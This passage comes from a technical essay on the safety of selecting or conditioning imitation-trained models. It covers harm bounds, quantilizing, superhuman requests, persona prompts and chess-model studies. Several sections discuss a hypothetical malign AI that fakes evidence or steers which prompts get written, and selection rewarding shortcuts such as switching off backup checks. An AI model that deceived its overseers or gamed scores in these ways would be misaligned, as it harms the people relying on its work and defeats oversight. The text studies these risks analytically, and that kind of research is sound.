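If the environment is deterministic, its responses can't change the chance of success. Every factor in the product for luck is then 1, and the deployed agent reproduces the successful episodes exactly. Plain text generation works this way, because the model's next state is always the existing text plus the token it just chose. An agent trained to imitate successful texts can therefore make a harm at most 1/p times as frequent, where p is the success rate for the prompt in use, not an average over many prompts.

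The bound also holds when luck comes after the last decision. A quiet server might help a finished script pass its speed test, but the script's chance of passing is at most 100%, so conditioning on a pass makes it at most 1/p times as likely. The one-round game is safe for the same reason.

A general guarantee, though, requires that nothing random happen between decisions. Language models that run commands, search the web or talk to customers don't meet this condition. If a repair command fails because a server is busy, the agent has been unlucky and must decide what to do next. A developer who trains only on successful repairs has few examples of that situation, and in all of them a later attempt worked.

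Imperfect training also has a larger effect in a random environment. Russo proves that if an agent's training loss is Δ nats above the minimum, its success rate differs from that of exact success conditioning by at most √(MΔ/2). In the proof, M is the largest factor by which the conditioned agent visits a state more often than the successful episodes did, though the main text inverts this ratio. For plain text, M is 1, so a Δ of 0.02 changes the success rate by at most 0.1. In the two-round game, M is 10.5, and the same Δ gives a bound of 0.32.

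ESPER suggests a way to restore the harm bound. Paster and colleagues prove that an agent can reliably achieve a goal only if, given the earlier states and actions, knowing that an episode achieved the goal provides no further information about the environment's responses. When this condition holds, the luck terms in the chain rule are zero and the deployed agent reproduces the selected episodes, so the harm bound holds again, with p equal to the probability of the label used for conditioning.

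That p can be much smaller than the success rate. In the two-round game, a luck-free label for "always gambles" can cover at most 1% of the base policy's episodes, because it has to include as many first-round wins as losses and the base policy rarely gambles again after a loss. The bound is therefore 100, and an agent that always gambles reaches it, since it gambles in both rounds 100 times as often as the base policy. In practice, ESPER has to learn its labels, and Paster and colleagues warn that this may fail if the environment is hard to predict. Any information about luck that remains in the labels weakens the guarantee.

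Removing luck from the score isn't enough by itself. In *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) estimate each action's average future reward and imitate only the actions whose estimates are above a chosen quantile τ in each state. With accurate estimates, this avoids the bad gamble in Paster and colleagues' one-step game. It also makes each action at most 1/(1 − τ) times as likely as under the base policy in any state, but these factors multiply across decisions, as in any step-by-step quantilizing. At τ = 0.9, the agent always gambles in the two-round game, so it is 100 times as likely as the base policy to gamble in both rounds.

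## How rare superhuman performance is under human behavior

So far the company has chosen p itself, for example by asking for the fastest thousandth of its programmers' scripts. If it instead asks for a job done better than people do it, human behavior determines p. On long jobs, p can be so small that P(H)/p, the upper limit on the harm rate, exceeds 1 and so rules nothing out.

### Why the cost grows with the length of the job

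Suppose a job has T independent steps, and people reach the required quality on any one step with probability r. The probability that they reach it on every step, and the KL divergence that results from conditioning on this, are

p = r^T and KL(Q‖P) = T ln(1/r)

Suppose the company is moving its servers to a new data center, which takes 20 scripts, and wants every script to be as fast as the fastest tenth of those its programmers write. Then p is 10^−20, and the KL divergence between the conditioned behavior and the programmers' behavior is 46 nats. If one migration in a million destroys the backups, the margin of 100 is enough for two scripts. At six scripts, the bound on the harm rate reaches 1.

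Asking only for a high average is less strict, because very good steps can make up for ordinary ones. But if the score of each step is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average of T independent steps has a standard deviation of only σ/√T. Beating the usual average by a fixed amount δ therefore gets harder as the job gets longer. The probability is at most

exp(−Tδ²/(2σ²))

| Number of steps | Average 0.5σ above the mean | Average 1σ above | Average 2σ above |
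|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 3.5 | 1 in 150 | 1 in 490 million |
| 20 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 2 × 10^17 |
| 100 | 1 in 270,000 | 1 in 5 × 10^21 | 1 in 7 × 10^86 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2 × 10^54 | 1 in 10^217 | 1 in 4 × 10^868 |

The exact probabilities are somewhat lower but shrink at the same exponential rate. Requiring an average one standard deviation above the mean lowers the log-probability by about half a nat per step, compared with 1.8 nats if every step has to be that good.

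For other distributions, large-deviation theory, the study of such improbable averages, replaces δ²/(2σ²) with

I(δ) = max over t of (tδ − ln E[e^(tX)])

where X is the score of one step minus its mean. The formula requires light tails, and with heavy ones the probability falls much more slowly.

Mroueh's limit on how much a policy can gain, applied to an average of normal scores, implies that any policy raising the average by δ, whatever method produced it, has a KL divergence of at least Tδ²/(2σ²). *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves a large-deviation result for a simplified language model without memory, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) treats models in which earlier tokens matter. The later paper also shows that if n is e^(md), where m is the length of the text, best-of-n approaches, per token, the best policy limited to d nats of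 KL divergence per token as m grows. At a tenth of a nat per token, a text of 500 tokens requires 5 × 10^21 draws.

### An underdog's winning streak

Chess ratings make it possible to calculate p for a request far above the demonstrators' level. In the Elo system, a player rated d points below an opponent has an expected score of

S = 1/(1 + 10^(d/400))

*CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026), a report on a chess model that follows written prompts, uses the same formula in reverse to turn match results into ratings. Under the formula, a player rated 800 points below the opponent has an expected score of 1/101, or about 1%. Draws count as half a point, so the chance of a win is no higher than that. If the games are independent, the probability of twenty straight wins is at most about 10^−40, and conditioning on them gives a KL divergence of at least 92 nats from the unconditioned distribution.

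For a harm with a base rate of one in a million, the bound exceeds 1 after three wins. The streak is also too rare to find by sampling in practice. At a billion 20-game matches per second, the first winning streak would take about 4 × 10^23 years on average. For the server migration, selecting one script at a time reduces the number of draws from 10^20 to about 200, but the divergence is still 46 nats.

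Harm can still be unlikely when the bound is above 1. As with blockwise best-of-n, a harm confined to one independent step becomes at most 1/r times as frequent, or ten times in the migration example. Harmful behavior that improves every step at once is much more dangerous.

Suppose one programmer in a million switches off the backup check on every server, which makes all 20 scripts fast. Honest work meets the standard once in 10^20 attempts, so nearly every migration that meets it will have the check switched off. The rarer honest success is, the more likely an apparent success comes from a shortcut.

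Likewise, if one player in a billion secretly copies moves from an unbeatable chess program, a streak of twenty wins is about 10^31 times as likely to come from such a player as from an honest underdog.

Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, found something similar in the public records of Lichess, an online chess site. Among players rated 2,800 to 2,900, 12% to 42% of the unfiltered data came from bots or accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules. Above 3,000, the share was 76% to 98%. Carlson removed these accounts, but a developer who left them in and conditioned on a rating above 3,000 would mostly be imitating them.

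### Averaging out people's mistakes

The calculation assumes that better-than-human work consists of steps people rarely take, but the best step is often also the most common one, and people go wrong in many different ways. Suppose that in every position 40% of players find the best move, and the rest are spread over many worse ones. If each move comes from a random player, the chance of 40 best moves in a row is about 10^−16, whereas a model that always picks the most common move plays all 40.

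Developers can get close to this by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favors likely outputs. At a temperature of 1, a model samples from the distribution it learned, and near zero it almost always picks the most likely output.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies when a model can outperform every expert who produced its data. It proves that a perfect imitator can't do this at a temperature of 1 if all the experts are equally represented on every input, because its average reward is the average of the experts' rewards, which can't exceed the best expert's. At low temperature, the imitator in effect takes a vote among the experts, which can outperform all of them if they make different mistakes.

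To test this, they trained 50-million-parameter models on Lichess games, using only games by players rated below 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The training data gave the moves as text, without the board or the rules. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess engine, at three reduced strengths.

| Highest rating in the training data | Approximate result near temperature zero |
|---|---|
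| 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 1,300 | 1,500 |
| 1,500 | No improvement on the best players in the data |

By the Elo formula, a player rated 1,000 would score about 5% against one rated 1,500. The gain from lowering the temperature seems to come mainly from avoiding occasional blunders. In positions from the weakest-trained model's games, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.2 percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. The model's move matched Stockfish's first choice 30% of the time, up from 23%.

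Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed to improve because stronger players' mistakes are less varied. A 1,000-rated player may resemble a 1,500-rated player who makes random errors, but this pattern doesn't hold between 1,500 and 2,000. They found that moves vary less in the higher-rated data, though they could check only common positions, mostly in openings and endgames. They also stress that removing errors isn't evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

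Low temperature doesn't keep the divergence small. In the 40-move example, the divergence is 37 nats, and one particular game becomes about 10^16 times as likely. But an act that is rare at every step becomes even rarer, because it is never the most common choice. The method is therefore much safer against rare single-step harms than its divergence suggests. It doesn't protect against a harmful combination of individually common steps, or against a mistake that most people make, which becomes universal.

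Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested voting on facts about fictional people and places. They simulated experts who each got a random 20% of the facts right and made independent errors about the rest. A language model fine-tuned on the writings of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

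They also simulated specialists, who write mostly about what they know. With enough specialists, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect even though each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. This violates the assumption that the base distribution is no better than one person. A copy of the whole population can answer legal questions like a lawyer and medical ones like a doctor, because those are the people who usually write about them. This requires no selection, so the population's original harm guarantee still applies.

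Imitators of very strong players have done less well. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) trained separate models on the games of ten grandmasters, whose ratings in the data averaged 2,817. Against Stockfish at its lowest level, the models scored only 58% to 66%, partly because any illegal move lost them the game. Restricting five of the models to legal moves raised their scores by 11 to 15 percentage points, but they were still far weaker than the grandmasters they imitated.

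Badanin's model always plays its most likely legal move, so it already has the benefit of voting. It learned from Lichess players rated at least 1,800 and reached 1,837 on Stockfish's scale, which isn't directly comparable with Lichess's. Further training on players rated at least 2,200 raised this to only 1,890, a much smaller gain than the difference in the players' ratings.

### One lucky find, or one good idea

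Some tasks need only one success, and that success is easy to recognize. Suppose a server keeps crashing and one unusual combination of settings would fix it. A programmer's guess is right once in 10,000 tries, and an automatic test can check whether the crashes have stopped. With 50,000 guesses from the imitator, there is a 99% chance of finding the fix.

This breaks the assumption that success requires many separate good steps. However long the settings file is, p stays at 1 in 10,000, so sampling can readily find a success. But the test has to be very accurate, because if it wrongly passes one bad guess in 1,000, about 91% of the guesses that pass will be wrong. Even when the fix takes little computing power to find, selection at this p can make a harm 10,000 times as frequent, which is 100 times what the company's margin allows.

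In other tasks, the steps are not independent, because one idea improves them all. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* imagines a biologist on their best day, having the best insight of their life. Suppose one programmer in 1,000 thinks of a better way to organize the server migration, and each of that programmer's scripts then has a 95% chance of being fast enough. All 20 are fast enough with probability

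p ≈ 0.001 × 0.95^20 ≈ 1 in 2,800

instead of 1 in 10^20. The cost of conditioning falls from 46 nats to 7.9.

When some people have a good idea, shortcuts also account for a smaller share of the successes. If one programmer in a million still switches off the backup check, it is off in only about 0.3% of the successful migrations, compared with nearly all of them when nobody has the idea. That share is still about 2,800 times the original rate. To judge the risk, the company needs to know how often people have such ideas and how often they take shortcuts, and it can't learn either from the quality of individual steps.

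### Requests beyond anything in the data

If no demonstrator ever reaches the requested level, p is zero and conditioning is undefined. An imperfect imitator M may still give the event E some probability. But if M is within ε of the demonstrators in total variation, that probability is at most ε, so

(h + ε)/M(E) ≥ (h + ε)/ε ≥ 1

The harm bound for an approximate imitator gives no assurance about such a request, because the demonstrators would never have produced any output that satisfies it.

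A model that takes the desired level as an input is even less constrained, because its training loss covers only levels that occur in the data. Two models with the same loss can behave completely differently when asked for a higher level. Their behavior there is extrapolation, and no density-ratio bound applies. Rawat makes this point about returns far above those in the training data. Such requests are common. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users of Decision Transformer generally set the initial target above the highest theoretically possible return.

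The chess model Maia-3, which predicts what a player of a given rating would do, shows how easy it is to make such a request. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, represent a rating k as a mixture of two learned vectors:

e_k = (1 − k/5000) · e_weak + (k/5000) · e_strong

The rating scale goes up to 5,000, but the strongest humans are around 3,000. If a user enters 4,000, the model will still produce moves, though there are no human games at that level for it to imitate.

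*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) found that raising the skill setting from 700 to 2,500, which covers most of the training range, steadily shifted the computations behind each type of move toward later layers of the network. These settings are all within the human range, so the result doesn't establish what happens above 3,000.

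Predictions become less reliable even where some human data remains. Carlson used engine search to correct Maia-3's predictions. The correction reduced prediction loss by less than 1% for players rated 2,500 to 2,800, but by 22% for those rated above 3,000, a group with only 105 verified human players. Carlson concludes that at this level the rating input is no longer well grounded and calculation matters more.

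At the other end of the scale, the model in *UniMaia* (2026) learned from no players rated below 600. When asked to play at ratings far below that, it partly reverted to stronger play. The likely reason is that its developers built it on top of a strong chess network, which a user asking for weaker play may not have known about.

*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* is more optimistic about unfamiliar requests. It notes that the image generator DALL-E 2 still drew normal-looking pictures when given gibberish, and that GPT-3 continued nonsense in an ordinary way. It treats this as weak evidence that such models remain predictable and safe even where they aren't competent. But a model that falls back on ordinary behavior when asked for superhuman work hasn't produced that work, so these examples reveal little about models that do.

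The essay also considers a model that imitates people by planning three moves ahead. Making it plan four moves ahead might change its behavior only slightly, but in a direction people wouldn't expect. The safety of extrapolation would then depend on how the model works internally, which isn't determined by how well it matches human data.

Extrapolation can succeed, as Abreu and colleagues found when they asked a model questions that required combining facts from two simulated experts, so that no single expert could answer. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple method based on which names and relations appeared together. Its accuracy rose above 60% when it first wrote out the linking fact. That step splits the question into two, each of which some expert could answer, so much of the gain comes from combining human knowledge rather than going beyond it. Their framework excludes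 the discovery of entirely new skills.

Some theorems guarantee extrapolation under certain conditions. In *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025), these conditions include how smooth the data-generating process is and how far the new case lies outside the data. A company asking for superhuman scripts would have to show that its case meets such conditions, not just that the model fits ordinary scripts well. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) notes that different kinds of models vary substantially in how well they extrapolate.

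Systems often exceed plain imitation by adding something to it, such as search. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a chess model trained on human games labeled with the players' ratings, which looks ahead using its own predictions of who will win. In nearly 7,500 games against people rated from 1,000 to 2,600, its strength differed from its opponents' by only 49 points on average. Versions without search matched their opponents much less closely, including at the grandmaster level of 2,500. Conditioning on a high rating was therefore not enough to produce play at that rating, even though some people reach it.

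In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained agents that did better than their demonstrators in Atari games and simulated robot tasks. Their method rewards an agent for exploring uncertain situations and states outside the demonstrations. The agent learns from the environment what the demonstrators never showed it by trying things they didn't do, and the guarantee from imitation doesn't cover those actions.

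## Why a prompt for superhuman quality is evidence and not the outcome itself

The easiest way to ask a language model for superhuman work is to describe the work as superhuman. If a user types "Here is a brilliant proof", the model continues with whatever tends to follow those words in its training text. Sometimes that is a brilliant proof, but it can also be a crank's proof, a parody, or an ordinary argument that its author overrates.

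### Results, claims and facts

When a company times its scripts and keeps the fast ones, it conditions on a result, so every script it keeps is fast. A prompt conditions on a claim about the result, which may be false. Users would often prefer to condition on a fact about the world, such as the author being an outstanding mathematician, but a model trained on text learns about authors only through text.

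*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) calls a condition of this kind an observation conditional and compares a model's training data to footage from a camera. A user can condition a predictor on footage that shows a diamond in a vault, but not on the diamond being there, because a thief may have put a screen in front of the lens. Developers can attach dates and web addresses to training documents to give the model better evidence about where a text came from, but these labels are still observations, and someone can fake them or get them wrong.

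A short calculation shows how much weaker a claim is than a test. Suppose one proof in 1,000 is brilliant, and writers describe half of the brilliant proofs and 1% of the others as brilliant. Then

P(brilliant | claim) = (0.001 × 0.5)/(0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.048

Suppose 1 in 1,000 proofs is brilliant, and a prompt's claim that the next proof is brilliant makes a brilliant one 48 times as likely. About 95% of the proofs that follow the claim still aren't brilliant. A perfect test would make a brilliant proof 1,000 times as likely, so every proof that passed would be brilliant.

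The 1/p limit on harm still holds, where p is now the probability of the prompt's exact words. But any particular 20-word sentence is extremely rare, so the limit is useless in practice. Most of that rarity comes from wording unrelated to harm. The true multiplier depends on how much more often harmful documents open with those words than documents in general do, which a user can't look up.

### An expert, a boaster and an AI system

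Suppose the company starts a file with a comment about the script, and the imitator writes the rest. In the training data, experts wrote 60% of the scripts, boasters wrote 39.9% and AI systems wrote 0.1%. Half of the experts' scripts are good, compared with 10% of the boasters' and 60% of the AI systems'. People wipe the backups in one script out of a million, and AI systems in one out of 10,000. The next table gives the share of each group's scripts that start with each comment.

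| Opening comment | Experts | Boasters | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tested before release" | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| "The best script ever written" | 0.1% | 5% | 5% |
| "Faster than any human could write" | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 10% |

If the comment is informative only about who the author is, Bayes' rule gives the following results.

| Opening comment | Expert author | Boaster | AI system | Good scripts | Wiped backups per million scripts |
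|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 0.1% | 34% | 1.1 |
| "Tested before release" | 82% | 18% | 0.05% | 43% | 1.0 |
| "The best script ever written" | 3% | 97% | 0.2% | 11% | 1.2 |
| "Faster than any human could write" | 0.4% | 28% | 71% | 46% | 71 |

The modest comment improves the scripts. The boast makes them much worse than they are with no comment, because experts rarely write that way. The superhuman claim produces slightly better scripts than the modest comment does, but the model is then mostly imitating AI systems and wipes the backups 65 times as often as it does with no comment.

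In this example, no comment can raise the harm rate above that of the most harmful group of authors. If people had written all the scripts, the rate would have stayed at one in a million whatever the company typed. The extra danger comes entirely from the 0.1% of scripts that AI systems wrote.

### When an AI is the likeliest author

Hubinger and colleagues tried two prompts on text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists. When they presented it as the title of a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote an introduction that claimed a full solution. The second document is more confident, but they point out that this doesn't show whether it was the model's best attempt at a solution.

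Their main concern is who would be likely to write a real one. An exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from exceptional human players in 1990, and from a computer by 2022. As AI systems improve, a request for better work therefore becomes a request to imitate an AI. In one example, text-davinci-002 wrote an essay about the future of AI and attributed it at the end to "an AI writer". When they asked for the author at the top of the page instead, the model gave the name Sophia. The essay may have shifted the prediction, but OpenAI had also trained this model to follow instructions, which could have biased it toward describing itself as an AI.

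If the most likely author is a malign AI, the model will imitate what that AI would write. This can be dangerous even if the model isn't superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare the model to a human researcher doing their best to say exactly what a malign superintelligence would say, and whose advice nobody should trust.

The argument rests on a comparison of improbabilities. Let p be the probability that people produce the requested text in the ordinary way, a the probability the model gives to a malign AI already existing, and s the chance that such an AI would make the text appear. Then

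odds of a malign AI author over an ordinary human one = a·s/p

Hubinger and colleagues take s to be about 1, because an AI that knew which prompts people would use could arrange for them to come true. If a is one in a million, the odds are 1,000 to one against a malign author for work that people do once in 1,000 attempts, and 1,000 to one in favor of one for work they do once in a billion. People complete the server migration at the required speed once in 10^20 attempts, so the odds there are 10^14 to one in favor of a malign author.

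The value of s is uncertain because a malign AI might have no interest in server scripts. If s is one in a billion, a malign author is very unlikely for the once-in-a-billion request. For the migration, the odds still favor a malign author by 100,000 to one, so the argument holds up best for the most extreme requests.

But people also make false claims. If one text in 10,000 falsely reports such a migration, a boast is 100 times as likely an explanation as a malign AI with s equal to 1. A prompt that merely claims superhuman quality is therefore more likely to produce bad work than sinister work. Hubinger and colleagues suggest ruling out jokes and fiction by conditioning on further observations, such as reliable news reports and cryptographically signed reviews. But better evidence that the work is real also makes a malign AI a more likely explanation. If only one boaster in a million could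 fake these observations, a malign AI that could fake them easily becomes 10,000 times as likely an explanation as a boast.

### Remedies and the state of mathematics in 2026

Hubinger and colleagues propose several remedies that keep p high. For example, a developer can ask for less by trying requests in order from most to least probable, measuring quality at each step, and stopping when it no longer improves, since going further adds risk without benefit. Hubinger and colleagues think nobody can safely use conditioning to get work beyond the reach of any conceivable human society.

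A developer can also split a project into parts that people could plausibly finish in a short time, and run the parts in parallel. Feeding one run's output into the next makes the work less plausible as human output, because a year's worth of research appearing overnight is much less probable than the same research appearing over a year. Running many parts in parallel also increases the chance that at least one run imitates a malign AI. If each run independently has a probability r of doing so, the developer should expect it to happen after about 1/r runs.

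Other remedies lower *a*. The prompt might describe a world in which a disaster has destroyed the chip factories, or a nuclear war has set back technology but left some researchers at work. This makes it less likely that anyone builds a malign AI later, but it can't rule out that one already exists and has faked the news. The model must also assign the described disaster a higher probability than such an AI. Training only on older text avoids some of the problem but gives up useful data. Removing AI-written text from the training set requires a filter that misses almost nothing, and a malign AI could still persuade people to write what it wants.

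Another approach is to accept that the author may be malign and restrict the output to something a computer can check, such as a formal proof. Hubinger and colleagues were pessimistic about this because people don't know how to formally verify most of what they want from a powerful AI. Mathematics is now an important exception. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. The correctness of a computer-checked proof doesn't depend on its author's motives. The company has no comparable check for everything a server script might do.

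The same proof shows how much more likely brilliant mathematics is to come from an AI than it used to be. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) says that language models can produce a decent and sometimes excellent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no human intervention. A model trained on recent mathematics therefore has some reason to predict an AI author even when the prompt doesn't mention brilliance.

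An AI author isn't necessarily malign, so these developments support only the part of the argument about AI authorship. But they still weaken the original guarantee, because an imitator of recent text copies a population that includes AI systems. Its harm rate therefore depends partly on theirs.

### Does a model treat its prompt as evidence?

All this assumes that a model infers a plausible world from its prompt and then predicts what happens in it. On that view, prediction has an advantage over optimization. A good predictor asked to continue a story in which someone gets a lot of paperclips would describe a trip to a shop, because that is the most likely way for someone to get them, while an optimizer would look for whatever produces the most paperclips.

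But "You are a very smart researcher who wants to help" is only a string of words, and conditioning on it is different from setting an internal variable for the researcher's ability. If prompts that a person would consider equivalent lead to radically different advice, the output depends more on wording than on any inferred author. A superhuman researcher is also far from anything in the training data, and a model asked to imitate one could fail in ways that resemble neither an expert nor a boaster, which the calculation with three groups of authors would not describe.

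Larger models may depend less on exact phrasing, and a sufficiently accurate model would plausibly infer similar worlds from similar descriptions, but this doesn't establish how close any actual model is to that ideal. The training text may also describe a world that differs from the real one. These doubts make it less certain that a model would imitate a malign AI, but they equally undermine remedies that work by describing a safer world, since those depend on the same inference.

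### Mistaking one's own output for evidence

A model that acts on its own predictions can go wrong even if it perfectly predicted the people it learned from. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. The training data come from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box.

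From these records, a model correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. Now the model has to choose, without knowing where the prize is. It samples a box from its predictions, which amounts to picking at random. If it then treats that choice as though the expert had made it, it predicts the prize with certainty, when the real chance is one half:

P(prize | the expert opens box 1) = 1, but P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

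The "do" is notation from the study of causation. It marks an action that someone imposes without the knowledge that normally guides it, so the action isn't evidence of where the prize is.

Ortega and colleagues give a longer example with a five-armed slot machine. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best, and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If arm 3 is best rather than arm 1, an expert is six times as likely to pull it, but the pull is only a third as likely to lose. A model that counts its own pull as evidence multiplies the two ratios, and so doubles the odds that the best arm is 3 rather than 1, even though it just lost. It should count only the loss, which cuts those odds to a third of what they were.

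Ortega and colleagues simulated two models, running each three times for 20 pulls. The model that counted its own pulls as evidence mostly played a wrong arm in two of its three runs, while the model that treated its pulls as interventions found the best arm in all three. Six runs are too few to prove much, but we can see from the arithmetic why the first model keeps repeating itself.

Ortega and colleagues apply the same reasoning to goals. Choosing a goal is an action, so conditioning on reaching it can give a model false information about hidden circumstances. A prompt that claims success can do this too. In a company's records, engineers write "The following command stopped the crashes" after they have tested the command. When a user types that sentence before any command exists, the model continues as if someone had tested the command. It may produce one that usually follows those words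 but is wrong for the user's server.

When a model writes a whole document alone, it should use its earlier words as evidence about the author. This keeps the document consistent, and the result is an exact sample from the distribution the model learned. Problems arise when the outside world responds, such as when a server returns an error or a user reveals what they meant. Ortega and colleagues expect these problems to be small when the responses are informative enough, for instance when an error message gives the cause of a crash.

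Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to let the model act during training while an expert, who must be available throughout, shows what they would have done at each step. They consider learning the same thing from a fixed set of records an open problem. They also warn that if a model's text enters the data for later training, that training will reinforce the model's mistakes.

### Chess ratings as claims of skill

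Chess models let us compare a claim of skill with the quality of play. In games generated by the language model in *The Chess Transformer* (2020), the higher-rated player won 70.9% of the time, so the ratings were good evidence about who would win but didn't determine the result.

Later models take a rating as a separate input. Allie, the chess model built by Zhang and colleagues, represents the rating by blending two learned vectors, as Maia-3 does. This avoids using a separate token for every rating, which would have left too few games for each and would not have encoded that 1,500 is close to 1,505.

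Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied how the player rating given to Maia-2, a model that predicts human chess moves at different skill levels, affects its internal activity. They chose more than a million positions in which the model blundered when given the lowest rating but found the best move at higher ones. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to the queen, from the model's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating.

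Next, they retrained only the final layer, which turns the internal activity into moves, to choose the best move at every rating.

| Rating given to the model | Best move found, original model | Best move found, retrained final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,200 | 14% | 83% |
| 1,200–1,399 | 44% | 85% |
| 1,400–1,599 | 62% | 87% |
| 1,600–1,799 | 78% | 88% |
| 1,800–1,999 | 89% | 91% |

So the model still has most of the relevant knowledge when it plays like a beginner, and the rating mainly changes how it uses that knowledge. The size of the effect is specific to these positions, because Jiao and colleagues chose them for their sensitivity to the rating. The retrained layer also learned only moves that Maia-2 already found at its highest setting, so the result doesn't suggest that a higher rating would produce superhuman play. It does show that a model imitating weak players can have much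 more chess knowledge than they do, and that a little further training can make it use that knowledge.

Ratings change how well Maia-2 plays because they correlate with the quality of moves in its training games. Badanin's chess model was trained without that correlation, since all the descriptions in its training data came from games between strong players. It plays at about 1,794 on Stockfish's scale with no prompt, and the prompts "play like an 800 rated player" and "play badly on purpose" change its strength by no more than the margin of error. Requests for strong play don't change it either. In Bayesian terms, the prompt's claim about skill is equally likely under good and bad play, so it leaves the prediction unchanged.

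Prompts that describe concrete behavior do work. Asking the model to castle queenside and attack with its pawns raised the share of games with queenside castling from 13% to 94%. Telling it to move instantly and ignore every threat lowered its rating to 1,605.

### Expert personas in language models

People very often make this kind of claim by telling a chatbot that it is an expert. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions in fields such as medicine, law and finance. The model answered each question with no role, with a general expert role, and with a more specific role that software selected in two ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which prompt had produced them.

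| Quality | No role | General expert | Best-matched specific role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Average of all six measures | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.38 |

Giving the model an expert role made its answers sound more expert but harder to read, and an AI judge found no gain in accuracy. Specific roles also made the answers longer. They helped slightly when people wanted advice and hurt when people wanted an explanation. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found a clearer loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with known answers. Accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one.

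In one example, a model was asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. It answered correctly without a persona, but when prompted to answer as a math expert, it counted 9 outcomes with a total below 3, when there is only one.

Long personas did improve scores for writing and for extracting information. On one test, a "safety monitor" persona raised the share of harmful requests that models refused from 53.2% to 70.9%. A persona can therefore raise or lower a harm rate, depending on what it describes.

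Hu and colleagues suggest that an expert persona puts a model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts. The boaster explanation would also predict lower accuracy, and neither study separates the two explanations. The personas were also ordinary human experts, so the results don't show what happens when a prompt asks for more than any human could do. For factual questions, a developer following Hubinger and colleagues' rule about asking for less would already leave out the expert claim, since it doesn't improve the answers.

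### Models trained beyond prediction

The chatbots in these studies are no longer pure predictors of text, because developers have trained them further to follow instructions and please raters. Hubinger and colleagues think many such models may still behave like predictors under some condition, but are unsure, especially about models trained with RLHF. Hu and colleagues found that the effect of a persona depends on this later training. Models optimized more heavily to follow system prompts lost more accuracy under a persona and gained more in safety. In models trained on another model's worked reasoning, any persona improved reasoning and coding, whether or not it matched the subject. They attribute this improvement mostly to the longer prompt, which would mean that the claim of expertise contributed little to it.

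*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes a way to extend the predictive view to chatbots. A model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, "Write a brilliant proof" is mainly a request to that character. The user's words are weaker evidence about who the author is, because training has largely settled that, so the possibility that the author is a boaster matters less than it does in a plain predictor. But the character is an AI, and its harm rate depends on how developers trained it, so human behavior provides no guarantee about that rate.

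Further training can also produce the quality that a prompt only describes. If developers reward a model for proofs that pass a computer check, it can learn to write correct proofs regardless of how the prompt describes them. The relevant risks are then those of optimizing a score, including harms that the score doesn't measure.

In the forum version of *the persona selection model*, Marks and colleagues leave open whether models will remain persona-like as developers use more reinforcement learning. The forum post *are we aligning the model or just its mask* contrasts two possibilities. The underlying network may merely run the Assistant, as an operating system runs a program, in which case making the Assistant safe might be most of what developers need to do. Or something other than the Assistant may drive the behavior, in which case neither a prompt nor a well-trained character would reliably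 reveal what the system will do.

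## What controlled experiments find about selection and filtered training

To measure how much selecting with an imperfect score harms quality, experimenters need to know the true quality of each output, which is unknown for most tasks. They usually treat one scorer, called the gold scorer, as the truth and use a weaker proxy to select outputs. They then select more and more strictly with the proxy and plot the gold score against the KL divergence from the original model.

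### How quality rises and then falls

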